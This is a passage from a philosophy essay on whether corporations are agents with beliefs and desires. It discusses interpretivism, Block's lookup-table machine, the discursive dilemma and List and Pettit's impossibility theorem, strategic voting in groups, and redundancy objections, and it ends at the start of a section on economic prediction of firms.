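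Velasquez cites newspaper reports from 1984 about National Semiconductor, a chip maker with defence contracts. The company pleaded guilty over a scheme that involved faked tests, which two workers had tried to stop. An observer might have predicted such a scheme by supposing that the company wanted to deliver on time, believed that full testing would make it late, and expected nobody to check. On Velasquez's view, the observer would have described a pattern in what particular people did, and the company itself had no intentions, though the people who faked the tests and the two who tried to stop them did.

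Velasquez also thinks that a central argument for corporate agency rests on a mistake related to the fallacy of division, the error of assuming that whatever is true of a whole must be true of its parts. An orchestra can fill a hall with sound although no single player can, but this does not show that the orchestra is something over and above its players. Similarly, the fact that something is true of a company but not of any one employee does not show that the company is an additional agent.

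The idea of as-if intentionality comes from John Searle, who contrasted three remarks about thirst in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). If someone is thirsty, they really have a desire. A French sentence that means "I am thirsty" is about thirst only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived from theirs. Someone who calls a dry lawn thirsty is talking as if the lawn had a desire, but it has none.

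A company contains a great deal of derived intentionality. The airline's sales forecast is about passengers because the people who write and read it understand it that way, and the same is true of its strategy papers and board minutes. A follower of Searle can therefore explain why the airline seems to have beliefs. On this view, all the real intentionality belongs to its members, its documents get their meaning from them, and the airline behaves as if it had beliefs because people with beliefs run it.

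Dennett replied to Searle that human goals are derived too. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", he imagines someone who wants to live to see the twenty-fifth century, can do so only by hibernating in a capsule, and builds a robot to carry and protect it. The robot has to find energy and avoid danger for centuries, and it may form plans that its sleeping owner never thought of. Searle would call its goals derived, since it has them only because of what its owner wanted. But natural selection produced human beings in much the same way, as vehicles that preserve their genes. If a person's goals can be real despite coming from elsewhere, a company's goals are not shown to be unreal just because they come from its founders and managers.

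This deals well with the question of where a company's goals come from, but less well with another difference between the robot and the airline. The robot's owner is asleep while the robot works, whereas the airline's managers interpret its documents at every step. An interpretivist can point out that a person's beliefs depend at every moment on neurons, and that no neuron understands anything. But managers, unlike neurons, have beliefs of their own, and these might explain the airline's behaviour instead. Velasquez's objection then becomes the redundancy objection, that the members' attitudes leave nothing for the company's attitudes to explain.

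The interpreter also depends on the members for the company's goals. One of Dennett's rough rules for ascribing attitudes, quoted by Stich, is that a system's desires are those it ought to have given its biological needs. People and mice need food and safety, so an observer can start with those. A company has no biological needs, so the analyst had to infer the airline's goal from its record of closing routes and its profit targets, which somebody chose. The analyst can still make good predictions, but this difference is a reason to doubt that the method applies unchanged to companies.

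The defence of corporate belief also depends on which version of Dennett's view it uses. In his early work he was willing to treat ascribed beliefs as "idealized fictions" in a calculus for predicting action, and anyone who bases corporate belief on that concedes most of what Velasquez wants. By "Real Patterns" he had moved to the milder position that beliefs are real in roughly the way that centres of gravity are. Nobody can find a centre of gravity by taking an object apart, but there are facts about where it is. Even then he allowed that two interpreters might find different patterns in the same behaviour. One analyst might ascribe to the airline a desire for profit and another a desire for market share, and they would treat different decisions as lapses. If both predicted equally well, Dennett would say that no deeper fact settles which of them is right. Many people who say that a company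 *really* wants something would find that hard to accept.

The strength of Velasquez's objection depends on how we read the premise. An interpretivist who thinks agency consists in predictability can fairly ask why anything more is needed, and appealing to Searle's distinction between as-if and real intentionality only restates the disagreement. The objection is much stronger if predictability is only evidence of agency, because a company with as-if intentionality would be just as predictable as one with real intentionality.

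### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that would behave intelligently without being intelligent. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of a certain length. Each time a person types a remark, the machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. If a conversation had only 20 turns, with 100 sensible remarks possible at each, the programmers would have to list 10⁴⁰ conversations. Nobody could build the machine, but Block thought this didn't matter, because he was asking what intelligence *is* and the machine is at least conceivable.

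An observer could predict the replies of Block's machine very well by treating it as a well-informed person who wanted to contribute to the conversation, even though it only looks up each reply in a table. Block concluded that the machine had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that all the intelligence in its replies was that of its programmers. If he was right, then whether something has a mind depends partly on how it produces its behaviour, and having beliefs must involve more than being predictable as if one had them.

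Dennett did not want facts about inner workings to matter in this way. Stich describes two robots, Ruth and Sally, that each behave like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes model Mary's as closely as you like. Sally runs a different program that produces the same actions, though its delays and errors may not match Mary's. Dennett held that all of Mary's beliefs and desires are as useful for predicting Sally's actions as for predicting Ruth's. His reason was that two people who both believe that snow is white may have brains that work quite differently, because their natures and upbringings differ so much. If sharing a belief required sharing a program, psychologists might one day discover that hardly anyone shares a belief with anyone else.

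One can accept this and still rule out Block's machine. Sally computes its answers, though by a different method from Mary's. Block's machine looks its answers up in a table, and nothing in the table does what a belief does for a person. When Maria learns that her train is cancelled, that one piece of information changes whom she calls, when she leaves and what she packs. In the table, each reply about the train is a separate entry written in advance, and changing one entry doesn't change the others. A defender of the standard could therefore require a system to store information in a form it can use for many purposes, without requiring it to run any particular program.

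Real companies meet this requirement. When the airline's analysts forecast that it will lose half its passengers on a route, the pricing department uses the forecast to set fares, the fleet planners use it to choose aircraft, and the finance department uses it to revise the budget. If the analysts correct the forecast, all of these decisions may change. The airline would be like Block's machine if its staff instead looked up every decision in a binder that listed a response to every possible history of the market. Parts of some companies are a little like this, such as a call centre whose staff read from a script. But when customers ask about something the script doesn't cover, someone in the company finds out what they want and adds to the script.

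The relevant decision procedures are the ones a company actually uses, which may not be those on its organisation chart. Danley argued against French that if the corporate internal decision structure is the official one, it does not reflect how people in companies really make decisions. If it includes whatever they really do, it cannot distinguish the corporation's own acts from those of employees who have overstepped their authority. Danley added that if the official structure, including the charter, defined what counts as a corporate act, a corporation could never act illegally. A predictive standard avoids this last difficulty, since the tobacco companies' deception was just as predictable from their aims even though it was illegal.

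Block's machine is therefore a good objection to the constitutive reading of the premise, but it gives us almost no reason to doubt that corporations are agents. Defenders can save the argument by adding a condition about inner organisation, which the companies they care about will meet. But they then have to examine a company's inner organisation as well as its record, and they are no longer claiming that prediction alone is enough.

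### Sentences about companies and the people in them

Kirk Ludwig (2017), in *Do corporations have minds of their own?*, tries to show that what we say about corporations can be true even if only individual people ever act. The account begins with status functions, which a thing can perform only because people collectively accept that it has them. A banknote, for example, can pay a debt only because people accept it as money. Ludwig's status roles are status functions that people fill and carry out partly through their own intentional actions, as a judge does in passing sentence. An institution is a system of such roles.

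Ludwig identifies a corporation with its shareholders. When they do not run it themselves, he treats its managers and employees as their proxy agents, meaning people whose acts count as somebody else's. For example, when a solicitor signs a contract to sell a client's house, the client has sold the house, even if they were asleep at the time.

The sentence "The airline cut its fare to £80" seems to report one act by one agent, the airline. On an analysis like Ludwig's, it means roughly that a number of people hold shares in a business, and that they and the people who deal with them accept rules under which whoever holds certain jobs may act for the shareholders. It also means that the person whose job is to set fares intentionally changed the fare to £80 as part of that job, and that under those rules the change counts as something the shareholders did in the course of their business. Every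 intention in this longer version belongs to the shareholders, the pricing manager or the other people who accept the rules.

Ludwig can also explain how companies outlast their staff. "The president has lived in the White House since 1800" is true, although no president has lived that long, because it refers to whoever held the office at each time. Similarly, the statement that Philip Morris denied the dangers of smoking for over forty years can refer to the people who spoke for it in each of those years. The company could also have had entirely different members, since other people could have filled the same roles.

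The weakest part of the account is its treatment of shareholders. A person whose pension fund owns a few shares in the airline may not know that it flies between these two cities, and it sounds odd to say that this person cut the fare. Ludwig can answer that clients often don't know what their solicitors are doing either. But a client can usually dismiss the solicitor and take back the money, while shareholders cannot withdraw their capital from the firm. Macey and Strine's description of a corporation as conceptually distinct from its stockholders is also hard to reconcile with the claim that it *is* its stockholders. Ludwig replies that the surface of legal language is misleading, and that the origin and purpose of the corporation make this clear.

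Belief is harder to analyse than action. One person can set a fare on behalf of others, but it isn't obvious how someone could believe on their behalf that a rival's price cut will last. One might analyse this belief as an assumption that the people responsible for forecasting have adopted as a basis for the decisions they make in their roles. This works well if a particular person has adopted the assumption, but less well for the tobacco case, in which a court could combine what several people knew. Ludwig considers various legitimate ways to understand ordinary talk of corporate belief and intention, and finds that none supports ascribing real intentionality to a group.

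If every such analysis succeeded, the truth of "The airline cut its fare" would not commit anyone to the existence of a corporate agent. That would remove a popular reason for believing in corporate agents, but they could still exist, even if, as Ludwig argues, an institution can be reduced to its members. A chemist can restate "the water boiled" as a long claim about molecules, and the water is no less real for that. The argument from predictive success would also be unaffected, because it starts from the success of certain predictions rather than from the grammar of ordinary sentences. A critic would still have to explain that success after rewriting every sentence in the language. Ludwig's account is useful to such a critic because it describes, in some detail, how individuals who occupy roles could behave together as one agent would.

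### Whether a company could have states of the right kind

Other critics begin with the nature of belief and desire and ask whether a group could have either. Leffler (2023), in *Desire, disagreement, and corporate mental states*, uses the idea that beliefs and desires have different directions of fit. A belief succeeds if it fits the world, and a desire succeeds if the world comes to fit it. Non-cognitivists about desire hold that no basic mental state does both jobs, so that beliefs only represent and desires only motivate. Cognitivists hold that some states do both, for instance because to want something is partly to represent it as good. The argument against corporate mental states then goes as follows:

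1. If corporations have irreducible mental states, the best realist account of them gives each basic state only one of the two functions.
2. The best realist account of corporations needs some basic states that have both.
3. Therefore, corporations do not have irreducible mental states.

To support the first premise, Leffler argues that non-cognitivism is the better account of desire. A smoker can want a cigarette while believing that there is no reason to have one. If the desire also represented a reason, the smoker's attitudes would contradict each other, and such contradictions would be widespread. Leffler adds that desires can be vivid in a way that beliefs are not, as thirst is on a hot day. Desires often persist despite evidence that they can't be satisfied, and they lead to wishful thinking, as when a heavy drinker looks for studies linking wine to good health. People also sometimes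 want things they see no value in, such as scrolling through news they have already read.

The second premise rests on the example of a fire brigade. When the alarm sounds, the brigade receives information that there is a fire and is at once motivated to put it out. Leffler thinks the information and the motivation are too closely connected to be separate states. If the alarm caused a belief and the belief then caused a desire, a brigade could know about a fire without being moved to do anything. If the brigade instead had a standing desire to put out fires, the new belief might fail to connect with it. An intention made up of a belief and a desire would have the same problem, since its parts could exist separately. Leffler argues that such gaps should not be possible, because putting out fires is so central to a fire brigade. A realist must therefore ascribe to the brigade a single state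 that both represents the fire and motivates the response, and there are probably no such states.

Leffler's argument about the fire brigade would also imply that a lifeguard has no mental states, which nobody believes. A lifeguard on duty responds at once to the sight of a swimmer in trouble, and rescuing swimmers is just as central to the job. A standing desire to rescue people and the belief that someone is drowning explain this response, although the two could in principle fail to connect. An organisation with no interest in putting out fires may not count as a fire brigade, but that is a fact about when we apply the name, and it doesn't show that the brigade's desire and belief are one state. The fire brigade is also an unusually favourable example for Leffler. An airline can easily learn that a rival has cut its fares and not care, if it was already planning to leave the route.

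Leffler considers the interpretivist's reply that people can always interpret a group as having ordinary beliefs and desires, and that this is enough for the group to have them. Leffler agrees that the interpretation is possible but finds it unsatisfying because the fire brigade, which should be a paradigm of group action, does not fit it. Leffler suggests that much talk of what groups want may be metaphorical, just as atheists can tell someone to go to hell without believing in hell. This response to interpretivism is therefore only as strong as the fire brigade example. Leffler also leaves for another occasion how corporations work without mental states, and so offers no rival explanation of why predictions about them succeed.

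Baysan argues in *Are propositional attitudes mental states?* that if groups can have beliefs and desires, then beliefs and desires are not mental states. He thinks that only beings with minds can have mental states, just as only physical things can have physical properties. On his view, a being has a mind only if there is something it is like to be that kind of being. There is something it is like to be a person, but he holds that there is nothing it is like to be a company or a rock. So if a company believes that its rival's fare will last, believing cannot be a mental state.

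Baysan's argument gives anyone who is certain that beliefs are mental a reason to deny that companies have them. Someone who finds the evidence for corporate belief convincing can instead accept Baysan's view that beliefs are realised by mental states in people and by non-mental states in groups, as a chess game can be played with wooden pieces or on a screen. Baysan isn't fully convinced that groups have beliefs, though he thinks there are reasons to take the idea seriously. He points out that his argument makes group belief easier to accept, because people who dislike the idea of a group mind can reject it without rejecting group beliefs.

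Baysan's argument depends on defining a mind by experience. A functionalist could say instead that anything with beliefs and desires has a mind in a minimal sense, and that a company has such a mind without having experiences. The disagreement would then be partly about how to use the word "mind". Both sides could keep their views on whether the airline's supposed beliefs predict its behaviour, so the argument does little to threaten the predictive standard. Whether something without experience can be responsible or have interests is a separate question.

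### Pettit on the charge of fiction

Several of these critics treat the corporate agent as a kind of fiction. Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, distinguishes three things they could mean by this and rejects all three in favour of a strong realism.

Group agents would be expressive fictions if people who ascribe agency to groups were speaking metaphorically. Leffler's comparison with atheists who swear and Searle's thirsty lawn both suggest this. But such metaphors support very few predictions. Nobody who calls a lawn thirsty expects it to look for water elsewhere when the sprinkler breaks. Analysts who say that an airline wants to protect a route do expect it to find new ways of doing so, and they may invest money on that basis. A critic can still deny that the airline has desires, but must then say that the analysts are using a successful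 but false theory rather than a figure of speech.

Group agents would be pragmatic fictions if the agency ascribed to a group belonged in the first place to some individual or set of individuals. Ludwig's view that a company's staff are proxies for its shareholders is close to this. It is very plausible for a firm whose sole owner makes every decision, but less plausible for a large company whose policy emerges from the work of many departments. The shareholders may have no opinion on the policy, and perhaps no single manager chose it.

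Finally, group agents would be theoretical fictions if we could explain the social world just as well without them. Whether we could depends on what a theory that mentioned only individuals could predict and explain, so an appeal to ordinary language or to the meaning of "mind" cannot settle the question. Moen (2023) returns to it in *Groups as fictional agents*, mainly targeting List and Pettit's realism. List and Pettit base their realism on how organised groups form and act on attitudes, and on whether somebody who knew every member's attitudes could have worked out the group's.

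## Whether group attitudes add anything to members' attitudes

If a company's beliefs were simply those of most of its directors, an analyst could poll the directors and would not need to mention the company's beliefs. Group-agent realists reply that the majority's answers do not always form a coherent set of beliefs.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose that three directors decide how the airline will respond to its rival's £80 fare. They agree that it should match the fare if and only if (*p*) the rival's low fare will last and (*q*) the airline will lose more than 400 passengers a day if it keeps its own fare at £100. Director A accepts both claims. Director B accepts *p* but rejects *q*, thinking the passengers are loyal. Director C accepts *q* but rejects *p*, thinking the rival will soon run out of money.

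| | *p*: the low fare will last | *q*: over 400 passengers will leave | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Director B | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Director C | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Each director's views are consistent, but one majority accepts *p*, another accepts *q*, and a third denies that both are true. An airline that held all three views would have reason both to match the fare and not to match it.

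Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts. A court should hold someone liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the person broke it. Three judges can divide on these questions as the directors do. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, show that the problem can arise wherever a group judges connected questions. In one of their examples, three workers who own their company vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will vote for it only if they believe that the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these conditions, so a majority accepts each condition but all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

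The questions can come up at different meetings. A political party may promise in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and then have to decide in September whether to cut other spending. A different majority may win each vote. Companies also make most of their decisions months apart, so those decisions can easily conflict without anyone noticing.

### The impossibility theorem

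The problem extends beyond majority voting. List and Pettit prove that no rule can satisfy together four conditions that majority voting seems to make attractive.

Let N = {1, …, *n*} be a group of at least two members, and let X be the propositions they have to judge, which include *p*, *q*, *p* ∧ *q* ("*p* and *q*") and ¬(*p* ∧ *q*) ("not both"). Φᵢ is the set of propositions that member *i* accepts. An aggregation function F takes all the members' sets and produces a set for the group, Φ = F(Φ₁, …, Φₙ). The conditions are:

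- Universal domain: F gives a result for every possible combination of members' sets, provided that each Φᵢ is complete, consistent and deductively closed. This means that each member takes a view on every proposition, never accepts a proposition along with its negation, and accepts whatever in X follows from the propositions they accept.
- Collective rationality: the group's set Φ is complete, consistent and deductively closed too. For each proposition φ in X, exactly one of φ and ¬φ is in Φ, and if Φ entails φ, then φ ∈ Φ.
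- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which views. For any reordering σ of the members, F(Φ₁, …, Φₙ) = F(Φσ(1), …, Φσ(n)).
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. Let δᵢ(φ) be 1 if member *i* accepts φ and 0 otherwise. Then there is a single function *f* from {0,1}ⁿ to {0,1} such that φ ∈ Φ if and only if *f*(δ₁(φ), …, δₙ(φ)) = 1.

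The three directors show why the conditions conflict. Two directors accept *p*, two accept *q*, and two accept ¬(*p* ∧ *q*). Anonymity means that only the number of supporters matters, and systematicity means that the same number must have the same effect on every proposition, so the board has to accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, then *p* and *q* together commit it to *p* ∧ *q*, which contradicts ¬(*p* ∧ *q*). If it accepts none, it has not accepted ¬(*p* ∧ *q*), so completeness requires it to accept *p* ∧ *q*. But *p* ∧ *q* entails *p*, which it has not accepted.

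We can extend the proof to any larger odd number of members by adding them in pairs. One member of each pair accepts both *p* and *q* and the other accepts neither, which keeps the three totals equal. In an even-numbered group, half the members can accept *p* ∧ *q* while the other half reject it. The group must then accept either both *p* ∧ *q* and ¬(*p* ∧ *q*), or neither.

The theorem rules out a method that never fails, but it does not establish how often a given method fails. If each director's opinions on *p* and *q* were as random as two coin tosses, there would be 64 equally likely combinations of opinions, and majority voting would produce a contradiction in six of them, or about 9 per cent. Real directors read the same reports and talk to each other, so the true figure could be quite different.

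### Ways out

To have coherent views, a group has to give up at least one of the conditions. Some groups can give up universal domain because their members' disagreements follow a simple pattern. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) calls this pattern unidimensional alignment. The members can stand in a line so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every proposition, so the majority's views are consistent because that person's are. The three directors can't form such a line. C alone rejects *p*, B alone rejects *q*, and A alone accepts "*p* and *q*", so all three would have to stand at the line's two ends.

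A group can give up anonymity by letting one person decide. List and Pettit think that many corporations do something like this when they rely on the directors to keep the company's views coherent. But if a single chief executive settles every question, the company's beliefs are just the chief executive's.

Another option is to give up completeness, so that the group sometimes takes no view. Suppose the group votes on *k* propositions, counting a proposition and its negation as one, and accepts only those that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support. The accepted propositions will then always be consistent. With three propositions, for instance, fewer than a third of the members reject each accepted proposition, so at least one member accepts them all. That member's views are consistent, so the group's are too. The drawback is indecision. The three directors would have to be unanimous,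 and since they don't all agree on any of the propositions, the airline would have no view about its rival.

The remaining condition is systematicity. Under a premise-based procedure, the group votes on the premises and accepts whatever follows from the results. The airline would accept *p* and *q*, and therefore "*p* and *q*", and match the fare. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the vote on the conclusion takes priority. The airline would reject "*p* and *q*" and keep its fare at £100. To be consistent, it would also have to reject *p* or *q*, but the procedure does not determine which. Pettit also favours a less mechanical approach, in which members take a vote, look for contradictions in the result and discuss which judgement to change.

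### What realists infer from the theorem

The premise-based procedure commits the airline to a belief that two of its three directors reject, and would commit the workers' company to a sacrifice that every worker opposes. The conclusion-based procedure produces the opposite decisions from the same opinions. Realists infer that knowing what a group's members believe about a proposition isn't enough to know what the group believes about it.

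For example, suppose the airline uses the premise-based procedure and C stops believing *q*. A still accepts "*p* and *q*", and B and C still reject it. But only A now accepts *q*, so the board rejects *q* and keeps the old fare. The airline's attitude to "*p* and *q*" has changed, although no director's has.

One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second does. In the example, the airline's belief about "*p* and *q*" supervenes on the directors' beliefs about all the propositions taken together, as long as the procedure stays the same, but not on their beliefs about that proposition alone. List can therefore maintain, in *Group agency and social ontology*, both that social scientists often need to ascribe intentional states to groups and that group agency has individualistic foundations.

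*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) questions the step from these facts to irreducibility. A group can believe something that few of its members personally believe, but its belief may still depend on a weaker attitude they have to the same proposition. After the premise-based vote, for example, B and C might go along with "*p* and *q*" as the airline's position while privately thinking it false. The airline's belief would then match what its directors accept on its behalf, proposition by proposition. This is a good objection to the inference, but the directors adopted this weaker attitude *because* the procedure produced that result, so nobody could have used the attitude to predict the airline's decision before the vote.

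### Voting against what one believes

The examples so far assume that directors vote honestly. Moen argued in *Redundant Group Agency* that they often have reason not to, and that this undermines the claim that people can predict groups by treating them as agents.

Suppose the airline uses the premise-based procedure and B cares most about keeping the fare at £100. B believes that the rival's low fare will last, but knows that saying so would help commit the airline to matching it, so B votes against *p*.

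| | *p*: the low fare will last | *q*: over 400 passengers will leave | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Director B | believes it but votes against it | rejects | rejects |
| Director C | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Airline | rejects | accepts | rejects |

The airline now rejects *p* although a majority of its directors believe it. C has the same reason to vote against *q*, and if both do so, the airline will reject two propositions that most of its directors believe.

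An outside analyst who has read about the rival's cheaper aircraft will expect the airline to believe the low fare will last, and so to match it. This prediction fails because the airline keeps its old fare. An analyst who knows the procedure and what each director believes and wants can predict both B's vote and the result. Moen concludes that in such cases we should take the physical stance towards the group, by which he means looking at the people who make it up, and take the intentional stance only towards those people.

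*Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen 2021) gives a more extreme example. A three-member political party will support cuts in greenhouse gas emissions if it accepts that emissions cause global warming, that the cuts will not harm the economy and that they will not intolerably restrict liberty. All three members believe the first premise. One rejects the second, another rejects the third, and both oppose the policy. Each premise would still win an honest vote, so the premise-based procedure would commit the party to the policy. To prevent this, the two opponents vote against all three premises, and the party ends up denying that emissions cause global warming, although every member believes that they do.

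Dennett allows that agents have some false beliefs, but expects an interpreter to be able to explain them, for instance by pointing out that the evidence was misleading or hard to collect. Moen argues that the party's false belief has no such explanation, because the evidence was plain and everyone had seen it. He thinks the party therefore fails List and Pettit's standard that an agent's beliefs should fit the facts.

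But an observer could have predicted the party's denial without knowing anything about its members. If the party had opposed every earlier measure to cut emissions, the observer could reasonably expect it to deny premises that supported the next one. People make the same kind of prediction about individuals, such as Moen's own example of Linda, who denies that emissions cause warming because she wants to go on consuming as much as she does. Moen is right that Linda differs from the party because she does not contain smaller agents who are trying to outmanoeuvre one another, but this is a difference in how the denial comes about. An observer could predict both denials by ascribing a desire that distorts what the speaker will admit. The tobacco companies' denials were predictable in this way, even though scientists inside the companies knew better.

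This reply is weaker in the airline case. B's wish to keep the old fare may be a private opinion that had never affected the airline's conduct before. An analyst who ascribed it to the airline after seeing the decision would be adjusting the airline's desires to fit its behaviour. When a decision depends on the private aims of one or two people, Moen is right that predicting it requires knowing about those people.

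Another of Moen's examples counts against him. A group gives one set of experts the right to judge *p* and another set the right to judge whether *p* implies *q*. Each set answers its own question "yes" and the other set's question "no", and everyone rejects *q*. The group still accepts *q*, because it follows from the experts' two answers. Moen thinks this could make the group's belief look inexplicable to someone taking the intentional stance. But that person assumes that the group has well-founded beliefs and that it draws the conclusions that follow from them, as it does here. Someone who asked all the members about *q* and counted the answers would wrongly predict that the group rejects it. This division of labour is also more typical of a large company than a board on which everyone votes on everything.

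### Who controls the outcome

Moen's later papers argue against the claim that a group with such a procedure controls its own attitudes. If B and C care most about the conclusion, the airline rejects "*p* and *q*" under either procedure. They vote honestly under the conclusion-based procedure, and under the premise-based procedure each also votes against the premise they accept. If each instead cares most about the premise they accept, they vote honestly under the premise-based procedure, and the airline accepts both premises and the conclusion. Under the conclusion-based procedure they vote for "*p* and *q*", which they think false, to get the airline to accept their favoured premise. The result depends on what the directors care about, whichever procedure the airline uses.

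The last case is the least convincing. B would have to want the airline to accept *p* so much that B was willing to have it accept *q* too, even though B thinks *q* is false. A director who wanted the airline to be right about both premises would have no clear reason to vote that way.

In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen adds that whoever sets the agenda may also decide the result. If B chairs the board and wants to keep the fare at £100, B can ask the board only whether to match the rival. If B cares more about getting *p* on record, B can have the board vote on *p* and *q* separately and accept whatever follows from those votes. Moen applies a principle of parsimony, on which we should ascribe no more mentality to a system than we need to explain its behaviour. Since the aims of individuals explain these results, he regards the group agent as at most a useful fiction. *Collective Agency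 and Positive Political Theory* extends the argument to legislatures, political parties and constituent assemblies.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any voting procedure with at least three possible outcomes, other than a dictatorship, will sometimes give somebody the opportunity to get a better result by voting dishonestly. Franz Dietrich and List later proved a similar theorem for judgements on connected propositions. But people who would rather be honest may not take such an opportunity, and List and Pettit's remedies in *Group Agency* rely on this.

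They first suggest choosing a procedure that suits what the members already care about. Members gain nothing by voting dishonestly if the group's judgement on each proposition that matters to them depends only on their votes on that proposition, and if an extra vote in favour can never turn acceptance into rejection. The premise-based procedure meets these conditions when everyone cares about the premises, and the conclusion-based procedure meets them when everyone cares about the conclusion. The other suggestion is to change what members care about, either by persuading them to give more weight to the premises or by creating a culture in which they earn each other's esteem by being honest.

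Moen answers that the first remedy is unavailable when members care about different things, as they often do. When they all care about the same thing, they would have brought about the same result under the other procedure anyway. The second remedy requires members to know each other's real opinions, to want each other's approval, and to get it by being honest. He doubts that being honest will get them approval if most members prefer the result of the dishonest vote. But he accepts that if members came to value honesty for its own sake, the procedure would make a real difference and we would have to treat the group as an agent to understand it.

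That concession makes the dispute largely empirical. Companies do not rely only on esteem to keep their staff honest. They also employ auditors, and they often get forecasts from people who have no vote on the decision and little to gain from it. These safeguards can fail, as the faked tests at National Semiconductor show. Moen has shown that dishonest votes and reports can make a group unpredictable from the intentional stance, but not that they do so often enough to make the stance useless. He says he thinks the stance is less reliable with groups than with individuals, but not that it always fails with groups. Pettit commented on Moen's first paper before publication, but neither he nor List appears to have published a reply to any of Moen's three papers.

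### Whether group states explain anything

The redundancy objection can also be made without appealing to dishonesty. Rupert, in *Against Group Cognitive States*, argues that if groups have mental states, those states must help to cause and explain something, and that in ordinary cases they don't. Suppose somebody says that Microsoft hired Sally because it intends to develop a new operating system. Members of a hiring committee voted to make Sally an offer, somebody sent the letter, and somebody else arranged the salary payments. Rupert thinks that these people's thoughts and actions, together with the documents they passed around, explain the hiring completely, so a further intention belonging to Microsoft would add nothing to the explanation.

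Rupert accepts that the sentence about Microsoft may still be true. According to the US census of 2000, the average American family had about 3.14 members, but no actual family did. In the same way, facts about individual employees can make it true that Microsoft intends something without Microsoft itself being in any mental state.

One objection is that the same reasoning would rule out people's beliefs too, since in principle neurons explain everything a person does. Rupert gives two answers. The first is that people have evidence of their own mental states from their own case, and nothing comparable supports those of groups. The second, which Rupert gives more weight, is that adding a new *kind* of state to our theories differs from adding more states of a kind we already have. Psychology introduces beliefs because they reveal patterns that we can't state in terms of neurons. But once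 we have ascribed beliefs to Microsoft's employees, ascribing more beliefs to Microsoft is wasteful unless they explain something that the employees' beliefs don't.

Rupert tests this on animals looking for food. If 80 per cent of the food is at one site and 20 per cent at another, roughly 80 per cent of the animals will go to the first site. Individual great tits already divide their visits between sites in proportion to the food they have found at each, so a hundred of them acting individually will spread out efficiently as a flock. We can therefore explain the flock's apparent problem-solving without supposing that the flock thinks.

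The airline's beliefs are not simple sums of this kind, as the discursive dilemma shows. Rupert could reply that individuals still produce every decision, since directors cast the votes and someone applies the procedure. That is correct, but it explains one decision at a time. It less clearly explains why Microsoft would have hired somebody for the project even if Sally had refused and a different committee had been in charge. List counts a state as a cause if it makes the difference to what happens, so on his account the company's intention may be a better candidate for the cause of the hiring than the particular thoughts of the committee's members. Rupert would not count this as a separate pattern, because combinations of individuals' thoughts account for every instance of it. The disagreement is therefore partly about what an explanation should do, and better predictions would not resolve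 it.

Bryce Huebner's *Macrocognition* (2014) defends group cognition on functionalist grounds. An individual mind, on his account, is already a collection of specialised systems that process different information and pass on their results, and none of these systems has the person's thoughts. A group can have a mind if it connects specialised parts in a similar way. But Huebner would not ascribe a mind to a group whose members carry out the plans of a few powerful people, or to one whose behaviour results from each member following simple rules, which would exclude the great tits. He also warns against ascribing to a group the same kind of capacity that its parts already have.

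This last restriction partly answers Rupert's complaint about adding more states of the same kind, but it also narrows the defence. The airline's three directors would probably fail Huebner's test, since each can already form a view on whether to match a fare. A large airline might pass if its forecasting, pricing and fleet planning together tracked a market that no employee could track alone.

Rupert rejected an earlier version of Huebner's argument, published in 2008. Huebner had pointed out that parts of a person's cognitive system can represent the same things as the person does, so Rupert's reasoning would make the person's own beliefs redundant. Rupert answered that a person's thinking just is the activity of these parts, and that there is no separate level of personal beliefs to lose. This saves his argument against group beliefs, but it implies that Maria has no beliefs apart from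 those of her parts, which few people who ask whether a company has beliefs in the way she does will want to accept.

### Irreducibility and prediction

List and Pettit's theorem proves something narrower than the claim it is often used to support, that we need group attitudes to predict what groups do. Suppose three people try to predict whether the airline, which uses the premise-based procedure, will match its rival's fare. The first infers the airline's beliefs from the published evidence, which supports both *p* and *q*. The second asks each director about "*p* and *q*" and counts the answers. The third knows the procedure and everything the directors believe and want.

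| | All directors vote honestly, so the airline matches the fare | B votes against *p*, so the airline keeps its fare |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider using the intentional stance | right | wrong |
| Pollster who counts opinions on "*p* and *q*" | wrong | right |
| Insider who knows the directors and the procedure | right | right |

The theorem explains the pollster's mistake but gives no reason to expect the insider to make one, because anyone who knows all the votes and the procedure can calculate the result. A group's attitudes can therefore be irreducible, in the sense that they do not match its members' attitudes proposition by proposition, and still be perfectly predictable from facts about the members. The theorem also does not guarantee that the outsider will be right, because a group with coherent views may still be badly informed or fail to act on its decisions.

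The outsider and the pollster disagree only when the directors' opinions conflict in this way. If directors vote dishonestly in a fraction *s* of those cases, the outsider is right in 1 − *s* of them and the pollster in *s*, so the outsider does better when *s* is less than a half. Neither the theorem nor Moen's examples give a value for *s*.

The insider does at least as well as the outsider in both columns, which is the best argument for redundancy. But to predict one fare, the insider has to know three people's opinions, their priorities and their guesses about each other. Nobody knows that much about a company with thousands of employees, so the insider is as unrealistic a rival as Dennett's Martians. Moen and Rupert can fairly answer that ordinary analysts do know something about a company's members. They cannot inspect a chief executive's neurons, but they can read the chief executive's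 speeches and look up what he or she did at a previous company. A fairer test would give two analysts the same amount of time, let one study the company's record and the other its senior managers, and compare their predictions of its decisions.

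## How well beliefs and desires predict what firms do

Economists have come closest to making such a comparison. They often predict what a firm will do by assuming that it wants profit and has accurate beliefs about its costs, customers and rivals, and in a few industries they have enough data to check those predictions. The argument's empirical premise is that intentional generalisations reliably predict how corporations behave. Philosophers have mostly taken this premise for granted, so the economists' work is the best evidence on whether it is true.

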